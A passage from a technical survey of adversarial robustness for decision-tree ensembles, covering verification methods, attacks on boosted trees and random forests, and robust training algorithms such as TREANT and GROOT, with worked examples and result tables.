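- (1 − 2·p1) + (1 − 2·p2) + (1 − 2·p3) ≥ 0

The first line is the distance x1 must move. It is 0 if x1 stays below both thresholds, 0.05 if it crosses one and 0.15 if it crosses both. The best solution is p1 = p2 = 0 and p3 = 1, with b = 0.15. For L1, the program would drop b and minimize the sum of the two distances.

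The program can also include facts about the data. If K yes-or-no features encode a single category, exactly one of them must be 1, so their p variables must add up to K − 1. This stops the solver from returning an applicant who is both married and single.

Letting the p variables take fractional values makes the program easier to solve. This cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a certificate, but it can be very weak. In the example it is about 0.067, at p1 = 0, p2 = 0.83 and p3 = 0.67, values that no real input produces. Chen and colleagues tried this on nine boosted models trained in the standard way. The certificates averaged between 12% and 31% of r* and took 43% to 90% as long to calculate as solving the exact program.

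On those nine models, the exact program took between 0.01 seconds per input, on breast-cancer data, and 68 minutes per input, on HIGGS, a large particle-physics data set. The number of trees doesn't reliably predict the solving time. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the program for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4. They then trained another model, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, to withstand changes to a limited number of pixels, and the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

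### Cliques of overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues developed a faster method for the L∞ norm. It checks whether any change of size at most ε can flip the prediction, and a binary search over ε then gives r*.

The method builds a graph with a node for each leaf whose box contains a point within ε of the input. It connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so a K-clique, which is a set of K leaves all connected to each other, contains exactly one leaf from each of the K trees.

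Each K-clique corresponds to a combination of leaves that some input within ε reaches, because axis-aligned boxes that overlap in pairs all share a common point. Three discs, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without having a point in common. On each feature the boxes are intervals, and if every pair of intervals overlaps, the highest lower end is below the lowest upper end, so all the intervals share a value. The set of inputs within an L∞ radius is also a box, so the argument covers it too. An L2 ball is not a box, so a leaf combination could pass all the pairwise checks while lying outside the ball.

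The question is now whether any K-clique has a total score with the opposite sign. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that the exact answer takes time of order

min{ n^K, (2Kn)^d }

For a fixed number of features, this is polynomial in the number of trees and leaves. With 100 trees, 16 leaves per tree and two features, the second expression is about 10 million, compared with 10¹²⁰ for the first. It is too large to be useful for images with 784 features. This is consistent with the NP-completeness proof, which uses a separate feature for every variable, so d grows with the number of variables.

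For larger problems, the method calculates an upper limit on the total score an attacker can reach. The simplest limit is the sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf score, calculated without checking whether a single input can reach all of those leaves. If this sum is too low to flip the prediction, the input is robust at radius ε.

The version of the example with incompatible stumps shows how this can fail. At ε = 0.17, x1 can range from 0.28 to 0.62, so the first two stumps can each reach their B leaf, but the third cannot. The highest scores add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which would flip the prediction, so the method can't certify the input. But the first two B leaves don't overlap, so no value of x1 can produce this total.

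Merging trees fixes this. The method takes a small group of trees, lists every combination of leaves whose boxes overlap, and treats each combination as a leaf of one larger tree. Merging the first two stumps gives combinations with total scores of −2 and 0. Adding the third stump's −1 to the maximum of 0 gives −1, which proves that the input is robust. Merging raises the largest radius the method can certify here from 0.15 to 0.2, which is the true r*.

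The merged trees can be merged again, and the limit gets tighter at each level until a single tree remains and the answer is exact. The last levels take exponential time in the worst case, but stopping at any level still gives a valid certificate. In the experiments, merging groups of two to four trees was usually enough for a useful certificate. On the nine standard models, the average certificate was between 66% and 100% of r*. The method was about 3,000 times faster than the integer program on HIGGS, but the speedup was modest on small data sets, such as 3.4 times on diabetes.

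With more than two classes, the method compares the predicted class with each rival. It reverses the signs of the scores in one class's trees to turn each comparison into a two-class problem. The smallest of the resulting certificates applies to the input. The same algorithm handles any box of allowed changes, so the limits can differ between features or directions. Chen and colleagues used this to find individual pixels that could not change the prediction for a digit at any value.

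### Abstraction and refinement

Merging trees is an example of a general approach called abstraction and refinement. Abstraction replaces the ensemble's exact outputs on a region of inputs with a range guaranteed to include them. For instance, adding up the lowest reachable leaf score in each tree gives the bottom of the range, and adding up the highest gives the top. The region is safe if the whole range has the original sign, and any point in it is a successful attack if the whole range has the opposite sign. Otherwise the range is too coarse, and refinement makes it more precise.

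Another kind of refinement divides the region and leaves the trees unchanged. For the incompatible stumps at ε = 0.17, where the first range is inconclusive, we can cut the region at x1 = 0.5. In the left half, the first stump can only predict A, so the highest total is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. In the right half, the first stump predicts B, but the second can only predict A, so the highest total is also −1. Both halves are safe, so one cut is enough to show that the whole region is safe.

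If a range is inconclusive, the procedure cuts the region again at another threshold. It always finishes, because there are finitely many thresholds and each tree has a single score in any region that no threshold crosses. In the worst case it creates exponentially many regions. It saves time when it finds early that large regions are safe, which is most likely when the radius is well below r* or when only a few trees have thresholds within that radius.

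### Stumps and the choice of norm

In an ensemble of stumps, all the stumps that test the same feature combine into one step function, so the total score is

F(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_d(x_d)

No leaf depends on two features at once. The choice of norm then determines whether exact verification is easy.

Under L∞, each feature can move by up to r regardless of how far the others move, so one can find the most damaging value of each feature separately and add up the results. L0 is also easy, because one can calculate the largest change in score that each feature can produce and change the most damaging features first. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, credit Andriushchenko and Hein with showing in 2019 that the exact robustness of boosted stumps can be calculated in polynomial time. That result does not extend to all norms.

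Under L1 and L2, the features share a budget, so an attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with the greatest total value under a weight limit. Any knapsack problem can be written as an ensemble of stumps with one feature per item, where the threshold's distance from the input is the item's weight and the gain in score from crossing it is the item's value. Exact verification under L1 is therefore NP-hard even for ensembles of stumps. The same argument works for L2 if the squared distance is the weight.

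For example, suppose an input has a score of −1, and three stumps on different features can add 0.6, 0.6 and 1.1 at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. Crossing the first two thresholds is the smallest change that flips the prediction under L∞ (size 0.1), L1 (0.2) and L2 (about 0.14), while crossing only the third is the smallest under L0. With three stumps one can check every combination, but with hundreds of features there may be too many.

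The problem is hard because boosting produces real-valued scores. If every stump has one equal vote, the possible gains are small whole numbers, so an algorithm can go feature by feature and fill in a table of the smallest change that gains one vote, two votes and so on, in polynomial time. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses a similar budget problem to check deeper ensembles whose structure is restricted so that verification is fast.

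### Searching for a successful attack

Most attacks are much faster than exact methods. Kantchelian and colleagues designed an attack for the L0 norm. At each step, it changes the single feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, stopping when the prediction flips.

Trying every value of every feature on the whole ensemble would be slow, so the attack uses a procedure called symbolic prediction. It follows all the paths an input could take through a tree if at most one feature changed, and abandons a path as soon as a second feature would have to change. At each leaf it records the feature, the range of values that leads there, and the change in score. Adding the score changes across trees shows which single feature change is best. This takes time almost proportional to the size of the model, while brute force multiplies that time by the number of trees. The attack is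 still greedy, so it can miss a small pair of changes if neither has any effect alone.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues instead starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves it closer to the original. It represents the current point by the leaf that point reaches in each tree, a combination they call a leaf tuple. At each step, it considers the possible tuples that differ in one tree's leaf, keeps those with the wrong label, and moves to the one whose box of inputs is closest to the original. It stops when no such move would bring it closer to the original.

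Suppose the attack on the original three stumps starts at (0.65, 0.5), where all three predict B. The nearest point with these leaves is 0.2 from the original input. Changing the third leaf to A reduces the distance to 0.15, which is optimal. But if it starts at (0.55, 0.5), where the stumps predict B, A and B, the attack stops at 0.2, because changing the first or third leaf restores the original label and changing the second gets no closer. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 20 random starting points and try small random changes when a search stops.

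The search is fast because it only has to consider some of the trees at each step. Changing one tree's leaf alone can reduce the distance to the original input only if the edges of that leaf's box keep the current point from moving closer. For a digit classifier with 784 features and 400 trees, the attack examined about 368 tuples per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

A simpler search that moves one feature at a time into the next box was slightly faster on the same digits, but its perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple search. Trying every leaf of every tree reduced the average to 0.081 but took 23 times as long.

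The table below compares clique-based certificates with leaf-tuple attacks on standard boosted models under L∞. The exact and certificate times come from Chen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same models but calculated r* on their own test examples, so each ratio uses the r* from its own paper, and the times are only roughly comparable.

| Data set | Exact time per input | Certificate time | Certificate / r* | Attack time | Attack size / r* |
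|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 1.06 |
| Diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 | 0.002 s | 1.05 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 23 s | 0.59 s | 0.81 | 0.22 s | 1.49 |
| Webspam | 47 s | 0.40 s | 0.66 | 0.05 s | 1.25 |
| Forest cover type | 355 s | 3.4 s | 0.79 | 0.04 s | 1.14 |
| Digits, all ten | 367 s | 5.1 s | 1.00 | 0.24 s | 2.07 |
| Fashion images | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 0.86 | 0.37 s | 2.15 |
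| HIGGS | 68 min | 1.3 s | 0.79 | 0.04 s | 1.00 |

The attack was nearly optimal on most of the tabular data, but its perturbations were about twice as large as necessary on the two ten-class image sets. It was within 7% of the optimum on eight data sets for random forests under L2.

Black-box attacks did much worse. They use only the model's outputs, and methods such as SignOPT and HSJA need hundreds of queries per step to estimate which direction leads towards the original input. On a tree ensemble, small test changes to the input often leave the output unchanged. On the ten-class digits, SignOPT's perturbations averaged about 14 times r*, and HSJA's about 8 times. Cube, which randomly moves a few features to the edge of the allowed range, did better, at 4 times r*.

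Another option is to make the trees differentiable for the duration of the attack. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each hard test of feature x_j against a threshold v with the smooth function

sigmoid( (x_j − v) / (τ σ_j) )

where σ_j is the feature's standard deviation in the training data and τ controls the amount of smoothing. This turns each tree into a soft tree, whose output has a gradient for the attack to follow. If τ is too small, the surface is almost flat between thresholds and the gradient is useless. If it is too large, the smoothed model no longer resembles the real one, and a change that fools it may leave the original prediction intact.

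Castiglione and colleagues add random noise to one feature at a time to help the search leave flat areas. They also save time by following one randomly chosen path per tree instead of every path. They limit each change in percentiles, so features on different scales don't need separate rescaling. For example, a radius of 0.2 lets a feature move by 20 percentile points of its training distribution.

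At this radius, the attack reduced a random forest's accuracy on German credit data from 72% to 45%, compared with 43% and 46% for two black-box attacks. On the Adult census data, accuracy fell from 78% to 7%, and the black-box attacks did about as well. So access to the trees produced few or no extra successful attacks on these forests. Random perturbations were much weaker, leaving accuracy at 71% on German credit and 44% on Adult.

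### Counting feature changes with circuits

The integer program has to be solved again for every input. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, instead do most of the computation once per forest. They convert the forest into a logical formula for each class and use these formulas to find the smallest number of features that must change to flip a decision, which is r* under L0.

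The conversion starts by dividing each continuous feature into intervals at its thresholds. Each tree then becomes a formula that is true when the tree votes for a given class. To count the votes, Ji and Darwiche use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of two-input comparisons that sorts any list. For true-or-false inputs, each comparison outputs whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Sorting puts the true values first, so with eight trees and two classes, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class.

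This step is cheap. Even for forests of 1,000 trees, it took at most 324 seconds on the data sets tested. The next step is harder: it rearranges the formula into a graph that never tests a feature for values already ruled out earlier on the path. From this graph, one can quickly extract a formula for the conditions that hold an individual prediction in place. Counting the necessary changes then takes a single pass:

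- a condition on one feature costs 1 to break;
- "P and Q" costs the smaller of the two costs, since breaking either part is enough;
- "P or Q" costs the sum, since both parts have to be broken.

The sum is correct because the two sides of an "or" never share a feature in this formula. For example, the smallest change that makes "x1 is at most 0.5, and either x2 is at most 0.4 or x3 is at most 0.2" false has size min(1, 1 + 1) = 1. In the first three-stump example, the smallest change also has size 1, because raising x1 past 0.6 is enough.

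Ji and Darwiche tested the full method on 19 data sets, with forests of 9 to 100 trees and a maximum depth of 4. Preparing the graphs took between half a second and 53 minutes per class. The slowest case had only 25 trees but 13 features, while a 100-tree forest on the four-feature iris data took 4 seconds. Once the graphs were ready, finding all the shortest ways to flip a decision took an average of less than 4 seconds per input on every data set.

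On every data set, including one with 34 features, fewer than two features had to change on average. L0 allows a feature to move any distance, so this doesn't mean that the forests are fragile under L∞. For example, a single change that flips a medical prediction might require a blood-test result that no patient has ever had.

### What model sizes are practical

Exact verification of a single tree is fast at ordinary sizes. For ensembles, Gerlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that verifying adversarial accuracy with an integer program took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set. In their experiments, the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the tuned models also differed in depth and number of trees, so it is unclear which of these factors caused the difference.

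Exact methods are therefore practical for many small and medium-sized ensembles, and for some with 1,000 shallow trees, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. Certificates are practical for larger models. Chen and colleagues verified a robustly trained boosted digit classifier with 200 trees in 12.6 seconds per image, and proved that it classified 78% of the test images correctly under every L∞ change of up to 0.2. The integer program took about 10 minutes per image. Checking 10,000 test images in sequence would therefore take 35 hours with certificates and about 70 days with the integer program.

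Calculating adversarial accuracy at a fixed radius does not require r* for every input, so one can combine the methods. A fast attack first finds inputs that are not robust. A certificate then proves that many of the others are robust, and only the rest need an exact solver. If the solver runs out of time on some inputs, counting them as failures gives a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound.

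## Choosing splits that withstand perturbation

Ordinary training ignores how close a threshold lies to the training points. Robust training instead scores each split by how well it separates the labels after an attacker has moved the points. The result is still a standard decision tree, so the verification methods above also work on it.

### Scoring a split after an attack

Suppose the training data have one feature, with class 0 at 1, 2 and 3 and class 1 at 3.2, 5 and 6, and an attacker can move any point by up to 0.3. CART would split at 3.1, which separates the classes perfectly. But the points at 3 and 3.2 are both within 0.3 of that threshold, so the attacker can make them swap sides. Each side then has two points of one class and one of the other, and the Gini impurity rises from 0 to 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² ≈ 0.444.

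A split at 4.1 puts the point at 3.2 on the wrong side even without an attack. The left side has three points of class 0 and one of class 1, and the right side is pure, so the score is (4/6) · 0.375 = 0.25. No point is within 0.3 of this threshold, so the attacker can't make the score worse.

| Threshold | Points that can cross | Impurity without an attack | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
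| 1.5 | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.1 | 3 and 3.2 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 4.1 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5.5 | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under robust training, the split at 4.1 therefore scores better than the one at 3.1 and, by symmetry, ties with the one at 2.5. A stump that splits at 4.1 gets five of the six points right with or without an attack, while one that splits at 3.1 gets all six right without an attack but only four under attack. No classifier can get more than five right under attack, because the attacker can move the points at 3 and 3.2 to the same place.

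Chen and colleagues write this as a max-min problem. Let S(j, η, D) measure how good it is to split the data D on feature j at threshold η, with higher values being better. Training then looks for

(j*, η*) = argmax over (j, η) of [ min over D′ of S(j, η, D′) ]

where D′ is any data set the attacker can produce by changing each feature of each point by at most ε. For impurity, where lower is better, the maximum and minimum change places, and training picks the split with the lowest worst-case impurity.

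Only the points within ε of the threshold on feature j can change sides. Chen and colleagues call these points the ambiguity set. If the set has m points, they can be split between the two sides in 2^m ways, and training would have to find the worst split for every candidate threshold at every node. Chen and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in general. It is much easier for two classes with Gini impurity or entropy, because the score depends only on how many points of each class fall on each side. If the ambiguity set has a points of one class and b of the other, there are only (a + 1)(b + 1) outcomes to consider. In gradient boosting, each point makes its own contribution to the score, so these counts do not determine it.

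Training has to use the robust score at every node. After the split at 4.1, ordinary training would split the left side at 3.1 and bring back the weak threshold. That split doesn't improve the robust score, because the attacker can push the points at 3 and 3.2 to the same side and leave the other side empty.

### Chen and colleagues' representative cases

For single trees, Chen and colleagues use information gain, the reduction in entropy that a split achieves. The gain is zero when the same share of each class goes left, so the attacker tries to make those shares equal. Let N0 and N1 be the numbers of points in the two classes at the node, and n0 and n1 the numbers that go left. The method looks for the arrangement of ambiguous points that minimizes

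| n0/N0 − n1/N1 |

In the six-point example, the split at 3.1 is certain to send two of the three class 0 points left. If the attacker sends the point at 3.2 left and the point at 3 right, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the closest they can get. The same rule works for Gini impurity. For each candidate threshold, the search takes time proportional to the number of points, so with n points and d features, one node takes time of order d·n².

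That is too slow for boosting on large data sets, where the score is

S = ½ [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ) ] − γ

Here G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over all the points at the node, the subscripts L and R restrict the sums to one side, and λ and γ penalize complex trees. Chen and colleagues calculate this score for only four arrangements and keep the lowest:

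- every ambiguous point stays where it is;
- all of them go left;
- all of them go right;
- every ambiguous point switches sides.

This adds only a constant amount of work per candidate. For the split at 3.1, the four impurities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.444, so the last arrangement is the true worst case. But the method can also miss the worst case. Suppose three A points are certain to go left and three B points are certain to go right, and there is one ambiguous A and one ambiguous B on each side of the threshold. Switching all four leaves the counts unchanged, and the highest impurity among the four arrangements is 0.32. An attacker who sends both ambiguous B's left and both ambiguous A's right reaches 0.48. (For boosted stumps, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calculates the worst-case loss exactly.)

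Chen and colleagues tested the first method on three small data sets and the four-case method on 11, some very large. The table shows the average r* under L∞ over correctly classified test inputs, for the models where they could calculate r* exactly.

| Model and data set | Training ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Mean r*, ordinary | Mean r*, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 0.3 | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
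| Single tree, diabetes | 0.2 | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 0.2 | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| Boosted, breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Boosted, diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Boosted, cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Boosted, ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Boosted, digits 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

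Robust training increased the average smallest perturbation (r*) in every case, by factors from 1.2 to 4.9. But training with a given ε does not make a model robust at that radius. For example, the robust cod-rna model was trained with ε = 0.2, but its average r* was only 0.054.

The single trees also became more robust under L1 and L2, although training considered only L∞. On ionosphere, the average smallest perturbation of the robust tree was 0.358 under all three norms. These averages can be equal only if changing a single feature is enough, so an attacker gains almost nothing by spreading the change over several features of this tree's input.

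### TREANT's attacker rules and solver

Calzavara and colleagues object that an attacker isn't limited to four representative cases. Their algorithm, TREANT, allows for every arrangement, using the threat model of rules and a budget described earlier. In their census experiment, for example, total budgets range from 30 to 120 units. A divorced person can claim never to have married, which uses 1 unit, and anyone can add up to $2,000 to their capital gain, which uses 50.

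TREANT avoids listing the arrangements by choosing the leaf predictions at the same time as it considers the attack. For each feature and threshold, it:

1. divides the points into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can afford to send either way;
2. finds the predictions y_L and y_R for the two new leaves that minimize the loss under attack,

 Σ_left ℓ(y_L, y) + Σ_right ℓ(y_R, y) + Σ_either max{ ℓ(y_L, y), ℓ(y_R, y) }

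 where y is a point's correct label and ℓ is the loss on one point.

It then keeps the split with the lowest total, sends each movable point to the child where its loss is higher, and records how much of the budget the move used.

The attacker can choose the worse leaf for each point separately, so the maximum in the last sum replaces the exponential search. If ℓ is convex, as squared error and log loss are, the whole expression is convex, and a standard numerical solver can minimize it over its two variables.

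Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven points labeled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can change a feature p by up to 1, and the candidate split tests whether p is at most 1. The points labeled −2 and −1 always go left, and the four points labeled 2 always go right. The point labeled 0 goes left unless the attacker sends it right. An ordinarily trained tree predicts the average label on each side, −1 on the left and 2 on the right, which gives a total squared error of 2 without an attack and 5 under attack. TREANT predicts −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right, which reduces the error under attack to 3.7.

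Checking whether a point can cross a threshold takes constant time if there is one rule per feature. If several rules affect the same feature, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the ratio of the budget to the lowest rule cost.

### Why locally robust splits can produce a fragile tree

Greedy training chooses each split based on an assumed attack, but an attacker sees the whole tree before choosing a perturbation, so splits added later can make that assumption wrong.

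In the seven-point example, TREANT's first split sends the point labeled 0 to the right child, where its loss is higher. Suppose training now splits the right child on a second feature, q, which the attacker can't change. The point labeled 0 ends up in a leaf with one of the points labeled 2, and the best prediction for the pair is their average, 1. The other three points get a prediction of 2. The right child's error falls from 3.2 to 2, so the split looks like an improvement. But the point labeled 0 now has an error of 1 on the right, compared with 2.25 on the left. The attacker therefore leaves it on the left, and the tree's total error rises to 3.75.

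The method of Chen and colleagues has the same problem. During training, it sends each ambiguous point down one branch, although an attacker can send the point down either branch of the finished tree. The method then chooses later splits in the other branch without considering that point, so they can create a leaf that misclassifies it.

TREANT prevents this with a condition called attack invariance, which requires that a new split never make a different route better for the attacker. When a movable point goes right, let γ be the smaller of its losses in the two new leaves. TREANT then adds two constraints:

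- every later version of the right subtree must give the point a loss of at least γ under its worst attack;
- every later version of the left subtree must give it a loss of at most γ.

If the point goes left, the constraints are reversed. The algorithm passes them down the tree, and the solver must satisfy them at each new split. In the example, γ is 2.25, so the prediction for the point labeled 0 in the right subtree must be at least 1.5. With 1.5 in the new leaf instead of 1, the total error under attack is 3.0, which makes the split worthwhile. The constraint keeps this point's error high on the right so that the attacker has no reason to move it to the left.

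With these constraints, the loss that TREANT minimizes at each step is the real loss under attack on the training data, up to the solver's precision. The resulting tree still may not be the best possible one, because TREANT never revises an earlier split and the constraints exclude some subtrees that might have been useful. The constraints also apply only to training points, so an attacker may still find a damaging route through the tree for a new input. In later experiments by Vos and Verwer, though, the existing greedy heuristics came close to the scores of globally optimized trees.

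The method has two further limitations. To track attacks with less computation, the implementation allows each feature that the attacker can change to appear only once on any path. In an ensemble, each tree trains against an attacker with a full budget, whereas a real attacker has one budget for the whole ensemble and has to fool enough trees at once. Calzavara and colleagues consider this safe, but it may unnecessarily reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

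They compared a random forest of TREANT trees with the four-case method and adversarial boosting on four data sets. In adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues add successful attacks to the training data before each new tree. The table gives the results for the highest attack budget, which was used in both training and testing. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

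| Data set | Majority class | Adversarial boosting: accuracy, AUC | Four-case method: accuracy, AUC | TREANT: accuracy, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 75% | 79%, 0.79 | 74%, 0.53 | 84%, 0.89 |
| Wine | 63% | 70%, 0.76 | 65%, 0.71 | 73%, 0.80 |
| Credit | 78% | 78%, 0.62 | 81%, 0.72 | 81%, 0.74 |
| Malware | 96% | 88%, 0.94 | 94%, 0.97 | 95%, 0.97 |

TREANT's advantage is large on census, where the four-case method was almost useless under attack, but small or absent on credit and malware. On malware, always predicting the majority class would have been more accurate than any of the three, so AUC is the more useful measure there. Calzavara and colleagues also used their own threat models, which differ from the equal L∞ changes for which Chen and colleagues designed their method. TREANT took about three times as long to train as the four-case method on wine and about the same time on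 credit.

Part of TREANT's robustness came from avoiding features that the attacker could change. On the wine dataset, it barely used residual sugar and volatile acidity, which the other methods relied on, though it still used the alcohol level. This works when an attacker controls only a few features, but it protects much less against measurement noise that affects all of them.

### GROOT's worst-case Gini impurity

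Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduce GROOT (Growing Robust Trees), which calculates the worst-case Gini impurity with a formula. Let L0 and L1 be the numbers of points from each class that are certain to go left, R0 and R1 the numbers certain to go right, and I0 and I1 the numbers that can go either way. The attacker sends y of the I0 points and x of the I1 points left, so the score is

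S_robust = max over 0 ≤ x ≤ I1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ I0 of S(L0 + y, L1 + x, R0 + I0 − y, R1 + I1 − x)

where S is the usual weighted Gini impurity of the two sides. Vos and Verwer prove that this function is concave in x and y and that its maximum lies on a line, which one can write as

(L0 + y) / (L0 + R0 + I0) = (L1 + x) / (L1 + R1 + I1)

Under this condition, equal shares of both classes go left, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result. Solving it directly takes constant time, while their search must go through the ambiguous points. GROOT takes the solution closest to the points' current positions, rounds it to whole numbers, and moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit.

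For the split at 3.1, the equation is (2 + y)/3 = x/3. The solution closest to the current arrangement is x = 1.5 and y = −0.5. Rounding and limiting these values gives x = 1 and y = 0, which swaps the points at 3 and 3.2 and produces the correct worst case of 0.444. In other cases, limiting one value without readjusting the other can leave the result below the true maximum.

GROOT also tests more thresholds than CART. Each training point contributes up to three candidates, its own value and the two ends of its perturbation range, because the set of movable points changes at those ends. A point at 3.3 with a radius of 0.2 contributes 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5. After choosing a split, GROOT randomly selects which movable points to send to each side so that the counts match the worst case. For n points at a node, the time per feature grows as n log n, as in ordinary training.

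Users can set a separate limit for each feature and direction. They can also specify that only one class moves, since a spammer wants to evade a filter but a legitimate sender has no reason to look like one. If only class 1 can move, the formula simplifies to

x = (L0·(R1 + I1) − L1·R0) / (L0 + R0)

In the six-point example, this lowers the worst-case impurity at 3.1 from 0.444 to 0.25, the same as at 4.1. Another parameter, ρ, sets the proportion of movable points that move, for cases where only some attackers try to evade the model. At ρ = 0, the score is the ordinary Gini score.

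Vos and Verwer compared single trees with a maximum depth of 4 on 14 data sets, using five-fold cross-validation and an L∞ radius of 0.1. They ran their own Python version of the four-case method and modified TREANT to match this threat model by letting an attacker change each feature only once. The table shows adversarial accuracy on six of the data sets and the average over all 14.

| Data set | Ordinary tree | Four-case method | TREANT | GROOT |
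|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Spambase | 34.0% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| Parkinson's | 17.4% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Wine | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Sonar | 4.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| Blood transfusion | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| Average of 14 | 55.9% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.9% |

All three robust methods did much better than ordinary trees. The differences between them are much smaller, and many are within the variation between folds. The blood-transfusion results are weak evidence because this radius is too large for that data set. TREANT did best on sonar and three other data sets, and Vos and Verwer suggest that its attack invariance constraints could be the reason. GROOT has no such constraints, so it can have the problem shown in the seven-point example.

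GROOT's clearest advantage over TREANT is speed. It was about 100 times faster on average and took about as long as the four-case method. In the conference version (Vos and Verwer, 2021), GROOT also trains random forests, and runs take seconds to minutes where earlier methods could take hours. *Decision Tree Learning* (Vos, 2025) also describes this work as speeding up a key operation of an existing algorithm.

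### Simpler boundaries and lower ordinary accuracy

Robust training can also act as regularization, discouraging a tree from fitting chance patterns. Chen and colleagues trained trees of depth 5 on artificial data sets with two features, and the robust trees had visibly simpler decision boundaries than the ordinary ones. A narrow strip drawn around one unusual training point gains little under the robust score, because the attacker can move the point out of the strip or move its neighbors in. This may be why the robust ionosphere tree was more accurate than the ordinary one even without an attack, at 98.6% compared with 92.9%. But that test set has only 70 inputs, so the difference amounts to four inputs.

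Making ordinary trees shallower is not a substitute for robust training. Chen and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, ordinary boosted models were much less robust than robustly trained ones at every depth and number of trees tested. A shallow tree has fewer thresholds, but ordinary training can still place them right next to the data.

Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy when the most informative thresholds lie close to many training points. In the six-point example, moving the threshold from 3.1 to 4.1 lowers accuracy without an attack from 100% to 83%. On real data, robust training lowered the accuracy of the boosted cod-rna model by 8.5 percentage points and that of the boosted HIGGS model from 76.0% to 70.9%. The average perturbation that a general-purpose attack needed to succeed on HIGGS rose only from 0.014 to 0.022. On the ten-class digits, that average rose from 0.072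 to 0.373 and accuracy stayed at 98.0%.

A larger model can recover some of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues had to use deeper trees in some of their robust models to keep them nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones. On the digits, the robust model was slightly less accurate after 20 trees, but the gap closed as boosting added more. More trees cannot recover accuracy that depends on distinctions smaller than the radius, such as the one between 3 and 3.2, so a larger ε than necessary can reduce accuracy without protecting against any disturbance that will occur in practice.

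## Robust boosting, optimal trees and relabelled leaves

A robust split score measures the damage an attacker can do at one node, but a series of splits that each score well can still produce a fragile model. Several methods therefore train the whole tree or ensemble to minimize its loss under attack. Some calculate that loss exactly, while others bound or estimate it.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues use the simplest approach, adversarial boosting, which adds successful attacks to the training data before fitting each new tree. For every training image, their greedy L0 attack changes up to 28 of the 784 pixels to lower the current ensemble's score for the correct label as far as it can. The altered copies keep their correct labels, and the next tree trains on both the originals and the copies. Each round replaces the old copies with new ones. Over 1,000 rounds, training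 used more than 11 million altered images, but never more than 24,000 images at a time.

On handwritten 2s and 6s, the resulting model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted model, though it needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4. It was harder to fool under L0 than the previous best model in the comparison, a support vector machine, but easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞. This is probably because an L0 attack can change a pixel by any amount, so training against it does not discourage thresholds very close to the data.

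The loss of robustness under the other norms is more certain than the gain under L0, because the reported values are only upper bounds on r*. The exact solver did not finish on this model, so Kantchelian and colleagues report the smallest perturbation it found within an hour.

Adversarial boosting does not guarantee robustness, because it covers only the changes that the attack finds. Suppose a feature can change by up to 0.1. A point of class A has the value 0.40 and its altered copy has 0.50, while a point of class B has 0.46 and its copy has 0.56. A tree can classify all four correctly by predicting B between 0.43 and 0.48 and above 0.53, and A elsewhere, but raising the original A point by 0.04 flips its prediction. The loss on the attacks found is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so minimizing it does not limit the worst case. The copies are also made by attacking the existing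 ensemble, so they do not account for the thresholds that each new tree adds.

### The exact worst case for boosted stumps

For boosted stumps under L∞, training can use the true worst case. Andriushchenko and Hein derive the method in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Let the label y be −1 or +1, so that the ensemble F is correct when y·F(x) is positive. The attacker wants to make this quantity, the margin, as small as possible:

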